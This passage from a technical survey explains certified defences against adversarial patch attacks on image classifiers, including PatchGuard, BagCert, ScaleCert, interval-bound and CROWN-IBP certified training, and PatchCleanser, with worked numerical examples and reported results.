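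- PatchGuard removes nothing, because the strongest window's share of the evidence is no more than T. Then e / (t + e) ≤ T, so e is at most tT / (1 − T), and the rival keeps at most t / (1 − T).

The limit is therefore t / (1 − T), which equals t under the default setting of T = 0. With that setting, the rival can't end up with more evidence than it had outside the patch on the clean image, however much the attacker adds.

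### Checking every window

The attacker can reduce the correct class's evidence to zero inside the corrupted window, and PatchGuard then removes the window with the most remaining evidence for that class. With BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the correct class can lose evidence from up to 72 of the 676 features.

To certify an image, PatchGuard checks every window that a patch could corrupt, which here means 21 × 21 = 441 positions. For each one, it calculates the least evidence that the correct class can keep and the most that each other class can keep. It certifies the image if the correct class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum at every position. The check uses features that the network has already computed, so it doesn't need to run the network again. The published pseudocode also accepts ties, although a tie could be resolved in favour of the wrong class. Exact ties are unlikely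 with logits, but a check on vote counts should require a strict lead.

Consider a grid with a single row of six features, a window of two and T = 0. The clean image gives the following evidence:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Without an attack, the correct class loses a window worth 11 and keeps 16, while the rival loses 3 and keeps 2. The check then considers all five places where the patch could be:

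| Corrupted positions | Correct class outside the patch | Strongest remaining window | Correct class keeps at least | Rival keeps at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

PatchGuard certifies the image because the correct class always keeps at least 7 units of evidence and the rival class never has more than 4. If the classifier added up the evidence without masking, an attacker who controlled positions 1 and 2 could remove the correct class's 9 units there and add 15 for the rival, which would then win by 19 to 18. With robust masking, the rival would still have only 4 even if the attacker added 1,000.

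### Choosing the settings

Xiang and colleagues tested most of PatchGuard's settings on ImageNette. A larger receptive field helps the network recognise objects but lets the patch corrupt more features. The table gives the window size and clean accuracy for a defence set up against 2% patches.

| Network | Window | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
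|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 8×8 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 6×6 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 5×5 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

BagNet-17 certified the most images, but its lead over BagNet-33 was so small that a user who cares more about clean accuracy could reasonably choose BagNet-33. On CIFAR-10, whose images Xiang and colleagues enlarged to 192×192 pixels for BagNet, BagNet-9 certified the most images against a 5×5 patch, at 51.7%, followed by BagNet-17 at 47.3% and BagNet-33 at 42.7%. However, BagNet-9's clean accuracy was eight or nine percentage points below BagNet-17's.

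The threshold T turned out to be best at zero. These are the results for BagNet-17 against a 2% patch:

| T | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False detections on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

A detector that raises a false alarm on every clean image lowers clean accuracy by only half a point, because each false alarm removes a window that the classifier can usually do without. Raising T avoids this loss, but the limit on the rival class's evidence also rises and is five times as high at T = 0.8 as at T = 0. Clean accuracy dips at T = 0.2, as it also did on CIFAR-10, probably because PatchGuard then removes windows from some classes and not others, which makes the comparison between classes uneven.

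The certified figures for thresholds above zero may also be slightly too high, because the published check assumes that erasing the correct class's evidence is the most damaging attack on that class. Take the one-row example with T = 0.9 and the patch at positions 1 and 2. After erasure, the strongest window holds 11 of 18, which is below the threshold, so the check counts all 18 for the correct class. But an attacker could instead plant 1,000 for the correct class at position 2. PatchGuard would then remove positions 2 and 3 as the strongest window, including the genuine 6 at position 3, and leave the correct class with only 12. This can't happen at T = 0, where extra evidence for the correct class never lowers what it keeps, so PatchGuard's main results are unaffected.

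The defender doesn't know the exact size of the patch and may choose a window that is too large. On ImageNette, this did surprisingly little harm. Certified accuracy against a 1% patch was 89.0% with a window of the right size and 86.0% with one meant for a 4.5% patch, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.6%. An oversized window that covers the patch also removes some of the rival class's genuine evidence around it, and Xiang and colleagues proved a tighter limit that takes this into account. With a window meant for a 3% patch, the tighter limit certified 87.1% of images against a 1% patch, and the basic one 83.0%. Oversized windows did more harm on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy against a 2×2 patch fell from 63.8% to 52.8% when the window was meant for an 8×8 patch.

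The number of images certified also depends on the type of evidence. With BagNet, PatchGuard certified 86.7% of ImageNette images against a 2% patch using logits, 77.9% when the logits at each position were converted to probabilities, and 74.1% when only the top class at each position was counted. When Xiang and colleagues applied robust masking to the bands of derandomised smoothing, probabilities worked best and logits worst. They attribute the difference to training, since BagNet learns from summed logits, whereas the band classifier learns to label one band at a time.

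On ImageNette, an easy dataset, PatchGuard certified 50.7% of images against much larger patches of 96×96 pixels, which can hide the whole object, and its clean accuracy was 91.1%. A 192×192 patch reaches every feature of BagNet-17, so the defence does no better than guessing.

### Defences without a masking step

Two earlier defences fit into the same framework. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) also uses BagNet's small receptive fields, but it keeps the corrupted features and limits their values. It replaces each logit u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1, so a corrupted feature can favour a rival over the correct class by at most 2. If the patch reaches k features, the defence certifies the prediction when the correct class's total lead across the other features is more than 2k.

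PatchGuard becomes Clipped BagNet if the defender clips with this function and sets T = 1, so that no window is removed. It becomes derandomised smoothing if the features are votes from bands or blocks of the image, again with T = 1. The limit t / (1 − T) is then infinite, so both defences depend on the limited size of each value or vote. Neither prediction rule uses the fact that the corrupted features are adjacent.

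Xiang and colleagues illustrate what this loses with a row of 11 votes in which C is correct and W is wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The patch can change any three neighbouring votes, so derandomised smoothing requires a lead of more than six. The lead here is five, so it cannot certify this prediction. Checking the patch positions one by one, as in the earlier example with dog and cat votes, shows that the correct class still wins by at least 6 to 5. Robust masking gives a wider margin, because the correct class keeps four votes after losing two to the patch and two to the masking rule, while the wrong class keeps at most two.

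For votes, masking never certifies fewer images than checking the patch positions one by one. Suppose the correct class leads by d votes outside a corrupted window of k votes. Without masking, the attacker can give all k to the rival, so d must exceed k. With masking, the rival gains nothing, and d only has to exceed the number of votes the correct class loses when PatchGuard removes its strongest remaining window. That loss is at most k, because the window also contains k votes.

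Robust masking improved only slightly on derandomised smoothing. With band votes as features, it certified 79.4% of ImageNette images against a 2% patch, compared with 79.1% for the original rule. Its lead over Clipped BagNet was much larger, at 86.7% to 60.9%, and the extra training that Xiang and colleagues gave their BagNet accounts for only a small part of that lead.

### BagCert, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert

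Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, replaced masking with votes inside a BagNet-like network. In their defence, BagCert, each small region votes yes or no on every class and the class with the most yes votes wins, so a corrupted region can't count for more than any other. Brendel and Bethge had already found that reducing BagNet's evidence to zeros and ones lowered top-5 accuracy by only three or four points at the best cut-offs.

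BagCert checks each patch position separately. For each one, the correct class must lead among the untouched regions by more than the number of regions that the patch reaches. On CIFAR-10, this condition certified about three percentage points more images than derandomised smoothing's condition did for the same networks. Robust masking could certify at least as many images as BagCert from the same votes when all the windows are the same size. Metzen and Yatsura suggest combining the two methods in future work.

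BagCert, whose guarantee comes from small receptive fields, also trains the network for the certificate. Its loss rewards a larger lead for the correct class up to a chosen margin, equal to twice the number of regions that the largest expected patch can reach. A yes-or-no output normally doesn't show which way to adjust the network, so BagCert uses the slope of a smooth curve instead when computing the adjustments. On CIFAR-10, it certified 60% of images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 86%, and at least 40% against rectangles of any proportions with an area of 24 pixels. Column smoothing's certified accuracy fell close to zero when those rectangles were 12 or 24 pixels wide, because wide patches touch so many bands.

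PatchGuard++, by Xiang and colleagues, only detects attacks. It masks every possible window of BagNet features in turn and classifies the remaining features each time. If any masked prediction is sufficiently confident and differs from the unmasked one, the defence raises an alert. A clean image is certified if all its masked predictions are correct and sufficiently confident. Wherever the patch is, one of the masks covers every feature it can corrupt, so the attacked image gives the same correct prediction under that mask as the clean one. If the patch has changed the unmasked prediction, the disagreement between the two triggers the alert.

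The required confidence controls how often the defence raises false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 28.0% to 39.0% against patches covering 2% of the image, while clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.9%.

In early 2021, provable patch defences typically combined small receptive fields with secure aggregation, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes this as the typical approach of recent ones. Later in 2021, *ScaleCert*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, replaced the small receptive fields with an ordinary ResNet-50. It keeps only the strongest 10–20% of positions in one of the network's early layers and sets the rest to zero, so only the parts of the image that feed into the surviving positions can affect the prediction. ScaleCert masks those parts one window at a time and compares the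 resulting labels. This takes fewer than 100 windows, whereas covering every position in the image would take roughly 36,000.

The idea came from observing that in about 75% of patched images, the 200 strongest positions in the first layer formed a single cluster, whereas most clean images had three or more. When Han and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to keep the first-layer values low, their detector still located the patch in 82.1% of cases, and the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%. The certificate relies only on the labels staying correct under every mask the defence has to test, not on this clustering.

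ScaleCert certified detection for 55.4% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 58.5%. Han and colleagues had to fine-tune the network to work with so few active positions, so the defence can't simply be added to an existing classifier.

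## How do interval bounds and CROWN-IBP certify a network?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds, layer by layer, how much a patch can change each value inside an ordinary network. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, which are 0 and 1 inside the patch and both equal to the pixel's real value outside it. If the resulting limits on the logits guarantee that the correct label has the highest logit, no patch at that location can change the prediction.

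Derandomised smoothing and PatchGuard use partial views or small receptive fields so that most of the evidence does not depend on the patch. IBP has no such restriction, so the patch may affect every value in the later layers. The proof succeeds only if that effect stays small, which depends on how the developer trained the network.

### From pixels to logits

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. Write each input's interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r, which is half its width. The intervals of the outputs then have

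midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. The signs don't affect the radius because the attacker can move each input either up or down. Most networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so IBP simply applies it to both limits.

In a small example, an image has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the patch covers the second. Hidden unit A adds the first two pixels and subtracts the third. Hidden unit B subtracts the third pixel from the second. After ReLU, the correct label's logit is 2A and the rival label's is A + B.

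| | Clean image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pixel | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unit B before ReLU | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Unit B after ReLU | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right label's logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Rival's logit | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The right label's logit could be as low as 1.0 and the rival's as high as 2.1, so these limits give no certificate. But the two extremes can't occur together, because the first requires A to be 0.5 and the second requires A to be 1.5. Chiang and colleagues avoid this error by subtracting the logits before calculating the limits. The right label's margin over the rival is 2A − (A + B) = A − B, which is at least 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

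That is much closer, but it still doesn't certify the prediction. No value of the middle pixel changes the prediction, because the margin never falls below 0.5. IBP can't show this because it treats A and B as independent, so it combines the lowest A, which occurs when the pixel is black, with the highest B, which occurs when it is white.

### Covering every location

One interval pass covers everything the attacker could put in the patch at one location. A single pass in which every pixel ranged from 0 to 1 would cover all locations, but it would also cover every possible image and so prove nothing. Chiang and colleagues therefore run a separate pass for each location. For each wrong label c, they take the worst result,

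m_c = the smallest lower limit on the margin over c, across all locations

and certify the image if this is positive for every c.

Each image needs (n − p + 1)² interval passes for a p×p patch in an n×n image. The standard 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 needs 784, although Chiang and colleagues write of "over a thousand" bounds. The standard 32×32 patch on ImageNet needs 37,249, nearly 48 times as many. Each interval pass takes about as long as two ordinary evaluations, one for the midpoints and one for the radii. Checking the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1.9 billion interval passes.

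Chiang and colleagues also adapted IBP to an attacker who may change any k pixels, adjacent or not. In the first layer, they widen each unit's interval by the sum of its k largest absolute weights. One pass then covers every choice of pixels, so certifying against this attacker can take less computation than certifying against a patch, even though the attacker is stronger. On MNIST, a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, reached 90.8% certified accuracy against four scattered pixels. The same type of network reached 91.5% against 2×2 patches when they trained it on every location.

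The shortcut works less well for convolutional networks, whose units each receive only a few pixels. With 3×3 filters, certified accuracy against four scattered pixels fell to 75.9%. The calculation lets the attacker choose the worst four pixels separately for each unit, so almost half of every unit's inputs can be attacked at once.

### Why the network needs special training

IBP ignores how the units' values depend on each other at every layer, and the errors accumulate. Suppose each unit has 256 inputs and the weights average 0.05 in absolute size, a plausible value before training. Each linear layer then multiplies the width of the intervals by 256 × 0.05 = 12.8. ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, so the net factor is 6.4, and three layers widen the intervals about 260 times. The units' actual values vary much less, because the contributions from positive and negative weights largely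 cancel.

Depth is therefore a bigger problem than width. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that, in untrained networks, the tightness of the intervals (how closely they match the true ranges) falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. An ordinary deep network may resist many patches, but its IBP limits are usually too loose to prove that it does.

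Training can tighten the limits because they depend on the weights. In the three-pixel example, halving the rival's weight on B raises the lower limit on the margin to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so IBP can now certify the network. The network is no safer than before in the worst case, because the true worst-case margin is still 0.5.

For an image with label y, Chiang and colleagues minimise

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_c)), summed over all wrong labels c

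The training loss is the usual classification loss, computed with lower bounds on the margins instead of the clean margins. Because the bounds account for every patch, this loss is at least as high as the loss from the most damaging patch, so reducing it improves the network's guaranteed performance. Training against patches found by an attack algorithm gives no such guarantee.

Minimising this loss from the start is unstable. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) attributes much of the difficulty to the very wide intervals in untrained networks. Earlier methods dealt with these intervals through long warm-up schedules. Chiang and colleagues, for example, began with zero-width intervals for the patch pixels and widened them to the full range over the first 121 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Other IBP methods often add the ordinary classification loss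 to keep clean accuracy up, but Chiang and colleagues left it out because it did not improve their certificates.

### All, random or guided locations

Training on every patch location takes 784 interval passes each time a CIFAR-10 image is used. Chiang and colleagues compared this "all-patch" training with two strategies that need less computation.

Random-patch training calculates the loss from a few locations chosen at random, usually between one and 20. Guided-patch training tries to find the locations that determine the loss. There are at most as many of these as there are labels, because each wrong label's worst margin comes from one location. A second network, a U-Net, predicts the margin for every location and label. For each label, the method then picks a location at random, favouring those with low predicted margins. The U-Net learns from the margins that IBP calculates at the chosen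 locations. Neither shortcut weakens the proof, because the final check still covers all 784 locations.

The results for the small networks below are averages over three designs. The large network has five wide convolutional layers. The number after each strategy is the number of locations per image. Times are in GPU-hours. All-patch training ran on four GPUs, so each hour of it counts as four GPU-hours.

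| Network and training | Clean, 2×2 | Certified, 2×2 | Hours, 2×2 | Clean, 5×5 | Certified, 5×5 | Hours, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all-patch | 50.9% | 39.9% | 56.4 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| Small, random, 1 | 53.6% | 21.6% | 0.6 | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Small, random, 5 | 52.9% | 32.3% | 0.7 | 39.0% | 14.6% | 0.7 |
| Small, random, 10 | 51.9% | 35.6% | 0.8 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
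| Small, guided, 10 | 52.4% | 36.0% | 3.7 | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Large, random, 10 | 64.7% | 49.0% | 9.5 | 48.6% | 29.9% | 9.4 |
| Large, random, 20 | 64.4% | 50.8% | 15.8 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |
| Large, guided, 10 | 66.5% | 49.2% | 12.2 | 48.4% | 29.0% | 12.4 |
| Large, guided, 20 | 65.8% | 51.9% | 22.4 | 47.6% | 29.6% | 23.8 |

All-patch training gives the best certificates for a given small network, but training a larger network on fewer locations is a better use of time. Against 5×5 patches, training the large network on 20 random locations took a third as long as training the average small network on all locations. The large network certified 30.3% of images, compared with 25.0% for the best small network. Chiang and colleagues did not attempt all-patch training of the large network, which they estimated would take almost 15 days.

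They conclude that guided training consistently beats random training by a slim margin. That holds for the small-network averages, but the gain against 5×5 patches was only 0.2 points for more than four times the training time. On the large network, random locations certified more images against 5×5 patches and took less time, while guided locations helped only against 2×2 patches.

The averages also don't show how much results differed between network designs. When trained with one random patch location per image, a small convolutional network certified 11.0% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, but a fully connected one certified only 0.1%. Convolutional networks use the same weights everywhere in the image, so training on one location probably helps at others too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network did better than the convolutional ones on MNIST.

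Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the intervals of neighbouring locations after the first layer, keeping the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. Merging locations in groups of four cut the training time of a small network by about a fifth but lowered certified accuracy from 25.0% to 24.2%. Larger groups saved little more time and lost more accuracy.

Certified training greatly reduces clean accuracy with any of these strategies. The large network's design reaches about 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but fell below 50% after training for 5×5 certificates.

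### CROWN's backward bounds

CROWN gives tighter limits than IBP on many networks because it keeps track of how different units depend on the same pixels. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above it. If a unit's value z before ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. A unit that is always positive or always negative needs no approximation, because ReLU is already a straight line over its whole range.

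CROWN starts from the margin between two logits and works backwards. At each ReLU, it uses the lower line if the unit increases the margin and the upper line if the unit reduces it. It then substitutes the preceding linear layer's formula for z, and repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels. This gives a single linear formula that the margin can't fall below. CROWN finds the formula's minimum by setting each free pixel to its lowest value if the pixel's coefficient is positive and to its highest if the coefficient is negative.

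In the three-pixel example, let t be the value of the middle pixel. Unit A is always positive and equals 0.5 + t. Unit B lies between −0.4 and 0.6 before ReLU, so its upper line is 0.6(z + 0.4). Since z = t − 0.4, this becomes 0.6t, and

A − B ≥ 0.5 + t − 0.6t = 0.5 + 0.4t

The minimum is 0.5, at t = 0. CROWN therefore certifies the prediction that IBP could not, and its bound is exact here. It combines the pixel's effects on A and B before computing the worst value, whereas IBP computes the worst value of each unit separately.

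CROWN needs l and u for every hidden unit, and the ordinary version is slow because it gets them by running the backward calculation from each unit in turn. In a network with L layers of n units, this takes roughly Ln times as long as evaluating the network once.

### CROWN-IBP

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the calculation fast enough for training. Their method, CROWN-IBP, gets the limits for the hidden units from a fast IBP pass and runs the backward calculation only once, from the final margins. The backward calculation takes about as long as one ordinary evaluation per class, so about ten evaluations on CIFAR-10.

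The loss for training combines both sets of limits:

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × loss computed from [(1 − β) × IBP limits + β × CROWN-IBP limits]

Zhang and colleagues usually reduced β from 1 to 0 during training. The tighter limits guide training at the start, when IBP's limits are too loose to be useful, and by the end the network trains on IBP limits alone.

Finishing with the looser limits can make sense because tighter ones don't always train better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared five ways of calculating limits on four datasets. Training with tighter limits generally gave worse certified networks, and none of the tighter methods consistently beat IBP. One reason is that with some of these methods, the loss jumps as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise. CROWN's α is a likely source of such jumps, because it switches abruptly between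 0 and 1. According to the paper, CROWN-IBP often beats IBP when training combines their limits, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A network trained with IBP is also easier to verify with IBP than with other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network this way for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. IBP verified 89.3% of the test images, while CROWN verified 34.7%. CROWN can be looser than IBP because the line it uses as a lower bound on ReLU may go below zero, though ReLU's output never does. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 1.1, the line goes down to −1, whereas IBP's lower bound is 0.

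Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP for an attacker who makes small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, it certified 54.0% of images, compared with 44.8% for their best IBP network. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 33.1% and 29.2%. These results don't measure how many images the method would certify against a patch. Chiang and colleagues knew of CROWN-IBP and used a similar warm-up schedule, but their patch results are for plain IBP.

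### Newer verifiers and patches

CROWN-IBP could certify against patches in the same way as IBP. A patch at one location gives every pixel a fixed interval, and the defender could take the worst margin over all locations. No published network appears to have been trained with CROWN-IBP against patches of arbitrary content, and the computation required may be one reason. If each location takes two evaluations for the IBP pass and ten for the backward pass, all-patch training on CIFAR-10 would need about 9,400 evaluations per image, compared with 1,568 for IBP. Training with 20 random locations would need only 240, so computation alone doesn't rule out using CROWN-IBP.

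It is also unclear how much CROWN-IBP would help. Zhang and colleagues consider linear bounds like CROWN's best for small changes and IBP best for large ones. Patch changes are large, since a patch pixel's interval is 16 times as wide as it would be if the pixel could change by only 8 brightness steps either way. But CROWN-IBP beat IBP on MNIST even when each pixel could change by 0.4 of the brightness range, so it may still be a useful way to start training.

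*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the closest adaptation. It applies CROWN-IBP to spiking networks, whose inputs are zeros and ones. For some data, it lets a chosen set of inputs take either value, much like the pixels under a patch. The method could certify an image only for that set because there were too many possible sets to check, whereas patch locations are few enough to check one by one.

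In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) checked every patch location with DeepZ, a tighter method than IBP. DeepZ writes each value as a midpoint plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns. If two units depend on the same pixel, their shared unknown can cancel out, much as in CROWN. A 2×2 patch on MNIST requires 729 separate proofs, one for each location, and Fischer and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating most of the work.

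A verifier can share part of a proof between patch locations. It first proves that a prediction withstands small changes to many pixels, then uses this proof to construct a box of values at a middle layer for which the rest of the network is certain to give the right label. If the box contains all the values that a patch at a given location can produce there, the proof for that location can stop at that layer. In a preliminary test with interval bounds on a five-layer MNIST network, 61.4% of the sampled patches fitted inside such a box at the first layer and 82.7% at the fifth. Sharing proofs is harder in convolutional networks, where a patch affects only nearby values until the later layers.

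On the first 100 test images of each dataset, DeepZ verified seven-layer, fully connected networks against 2×2 patches in 97.0% of cases for MNIST and 42.2% for CIFAR-10. Since 42.2% of 100 images is not a whole number, the figure may be a share of the correctly labelled images, so it isn't directly comparable with Chiang and colleagues' certified accuracy.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, check all the patch locations together. They divide the image into fixed 2×2 blocks and limit the total change across all blocks to what the attacker could make in one. This limit also allows changes that a real patch could not make, such as small changes spread over many blocks, but a proof that covers them also covers every single-block attack. They then search for the most damaging change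 using a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem over a matrix of products of the network's values.

On a small network trained against attacks, this method verified 91% of 100 MNIST images, compared with 47% for CROWN and 2% for CROWN-IBP. On a larger network with ordinary training, CROWN verified 84% of images and the new method 69%. The CROWN-IBP result is little evidence of how well it could protect against patches, because Nakagawa and colleagues used it only to check networks that they had trained in other ways, and they describe it as a verifier for changes to the whole image.

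Their attacker is also much weaker than a patch attacker. In the test with the 91% result, the attacker could change a block by at most 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Turning four pixels from black to white is a change of 2. The blocks don't overlap, so the proofs don't cover a patch that straddles two of them. Each proof also rules out only one chosen wrong label. The networks had two or three fully connected layers of at most 100 units.

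α,β-CROWN, a more powerful successor to CROWN, already accepts the kind of input that a patch produces. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it takes a range for each input and calculates linear bounds. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the ranges into smaller ones and tries again. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), it supports convolutional networks and transformers. A defender could run it once for each patch location. However, a 5×5 colour patch has 75 free values, and halving each range just once would produce about 4 × 10²² cases, so the verifier would have to succeed after far fewer splits.

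### The limits of scaling up

Chiang and colleagues considered their method unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its current form. Random-patch training avoids using all 37,249 patch locations for each training image, but a sample of 20 would cover only 0.05% of them, compared with 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Guided-patch training picks one location per label, or 1,000 per image on ImageNet, and its U-Net would have to predict about 37 million margins. Good accuracy on photographs also usually requires deep networks, and depth loosens IBP's bounds fastest.

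IBP is still widely used. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods, though these mostly address small changes to every pixel. Their standard tests still use small images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet among the regularly used datasets. Tiny ImageNet images measure 64×64 pixels, and at that size a 9×9 patch covers 2% of the image and already has 3,136 possible locations.

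## How can masking the image protect an unmodified classifier?

PatchCleanser is a recovery defence that covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. It repeats this with the mask in different places, chosen so that at least one mask hides the entire patch and the classifier receives no attacked pixels. The defender doesn't know which mask this is, so PatchCleanser adds a second mask to find a label that the patch cannot have produced.

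PatchCleanser uses only the labels that the classifier returns, so its proof holds for any network. Interval bounds, by contrast, depend on special training, and PatchGuard on a network with small receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor self-attention. Their main results come from networks with some extra training on partly masked images, which lets PatchCleanser certify more images but isn't required for the proof.

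### A set of masks that covers every patch

A covering mask set is a set of masks in which at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever the patch lies. The simplest such set has one patch-sized mask for every patch position. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, that would take 37,249 masks. A mask larger than the patch covers many positions at once, so the defender needs fewer masks.

Along one axis, let the image be n pixels wide, the patch p and the mask m. A mask that starts at column i hides every patch that starts anywhere from column i to column i + m − p, which is m − p + 1 possible starts. The next mask can therefore start at most m − p + 1 columns further on, or a patch could escape both. The defender chooses the number of masks per axis, k, and calculates the stride s (the distance between neighbouring masks) and the mask width:

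s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Counting columns from zero, the first five masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. The sixth would extend past the edge of the image if it started at column 165, so it starts at column 160.

The first mask hides any patch that starts at columns 0 to 32, the second any patch that starts at columns 33 to 65, and so on. The last one hides those that start at columns 160 to 192, and column 192 is the furthest right a 32-pixel patch can start. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each of which hides about 8% of the image.

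### Two rounds of masking

A majority vote over the 36 labels would not be safe. In about 95% of patch positions, only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch. The attacker may then be able to control the other 35 labels. PatchCleanser therefore works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label, called the majority label. It then tests every mask that gave a different label. It keeps that mask on the image, adds each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the image again. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
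3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

On a clean photo of a dog, all 36 masks usually lead to "dog", and PatchCleanser stops after the first round. Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch designed to produce "cat". In this invented example, 33 masks lead to "cat", two to "fox" and one to "dog". PatchCleanser tests the three minority masks:

| First mask | First-round label | Labels with a second mask | Result |
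|---|---|---|---|
| Hides part of the patch | fox | fox 35, dog 1 | rejected |
| Hides part of the patch | fox | fox 29, cat 6, dog 1 | rejected |
| Hides the whole patch | dog | dog 36 | PatchCleanser returns "dog" |

The attacker can make the classifier predict "fox" under most second masks, but one of those masks hides the patch and restores the "dog" prediction. The third mask already hides the patch, so when a second mask is added, the classifier only has to recognise a dog with two squares missing.

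The second round can also cause mistakes on clean images. If a mask covers the dog's head, the classifier may predict "fox" and continue to do so whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser then returns "fox", even though the majority prediction was correct. This seems to be uncommon, since the ViT's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.8% without masks to 83.9% with masks for a 2% patch.

### Why a patch can't change the answer

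PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier gives the true label under every pair of masks. Let x be the clean image, y its true label and f(x, a, b) the classifier's label when masks a and b cover the image. The condition is

f(x, a, b) = y for all masks a and b in the covering set

The two masks may be the same, so the condition also requires the right label under every single mask.

Now take any attacked image x′ and let h be a mask that hides the whole patch. The two images differ only inside the patch, so they become identical once h covers it. For every other mask b, it follows that f(x′, h, b) = f(x, h, b) = y. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways:

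- **All first-round labels agree.** Mask h is one of the 36 masks and gives y, so the label they agree on is y.
- **A minority label passes the second round.** Call its first mask a. The second round includes h, which hides the patch and gives y. It also includes a itself, which changes nothing and gives the first-round label again. If all 36 labels agree, the first-round label must be y.
- **PatchCleanser returns the majority label.** Suppose this label were wrong. Then h, which gives y, would be a minority mask, and PatchCleanser would have tested it. All 36 second-round labels would have been y, so PatchCleanser would already have returned y. The majority label must therefore be y.

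No patch that fits the threat model can change the result, whatever its content. PatchCleanser only classifies masked copies of the image, so the proof doesn't involve the classifier's prediction on the unmasked image.

PatchCleanser cannot certify an image if the classifier gives a wrong answer under any pair of masks. Suppose that masks a and b together hide so much of the dog that the classifier answers "fox". An attacker can place the patch where only mask b hides it. When PatchCleanser tests mask b by adding mask a, the answer changes from "dog" to "fox", so PatchCleanser rejects the right label. To succeed, the attacker still needs a patch that makes a wrong label win under the remaining masks, and such a patch may not exist.

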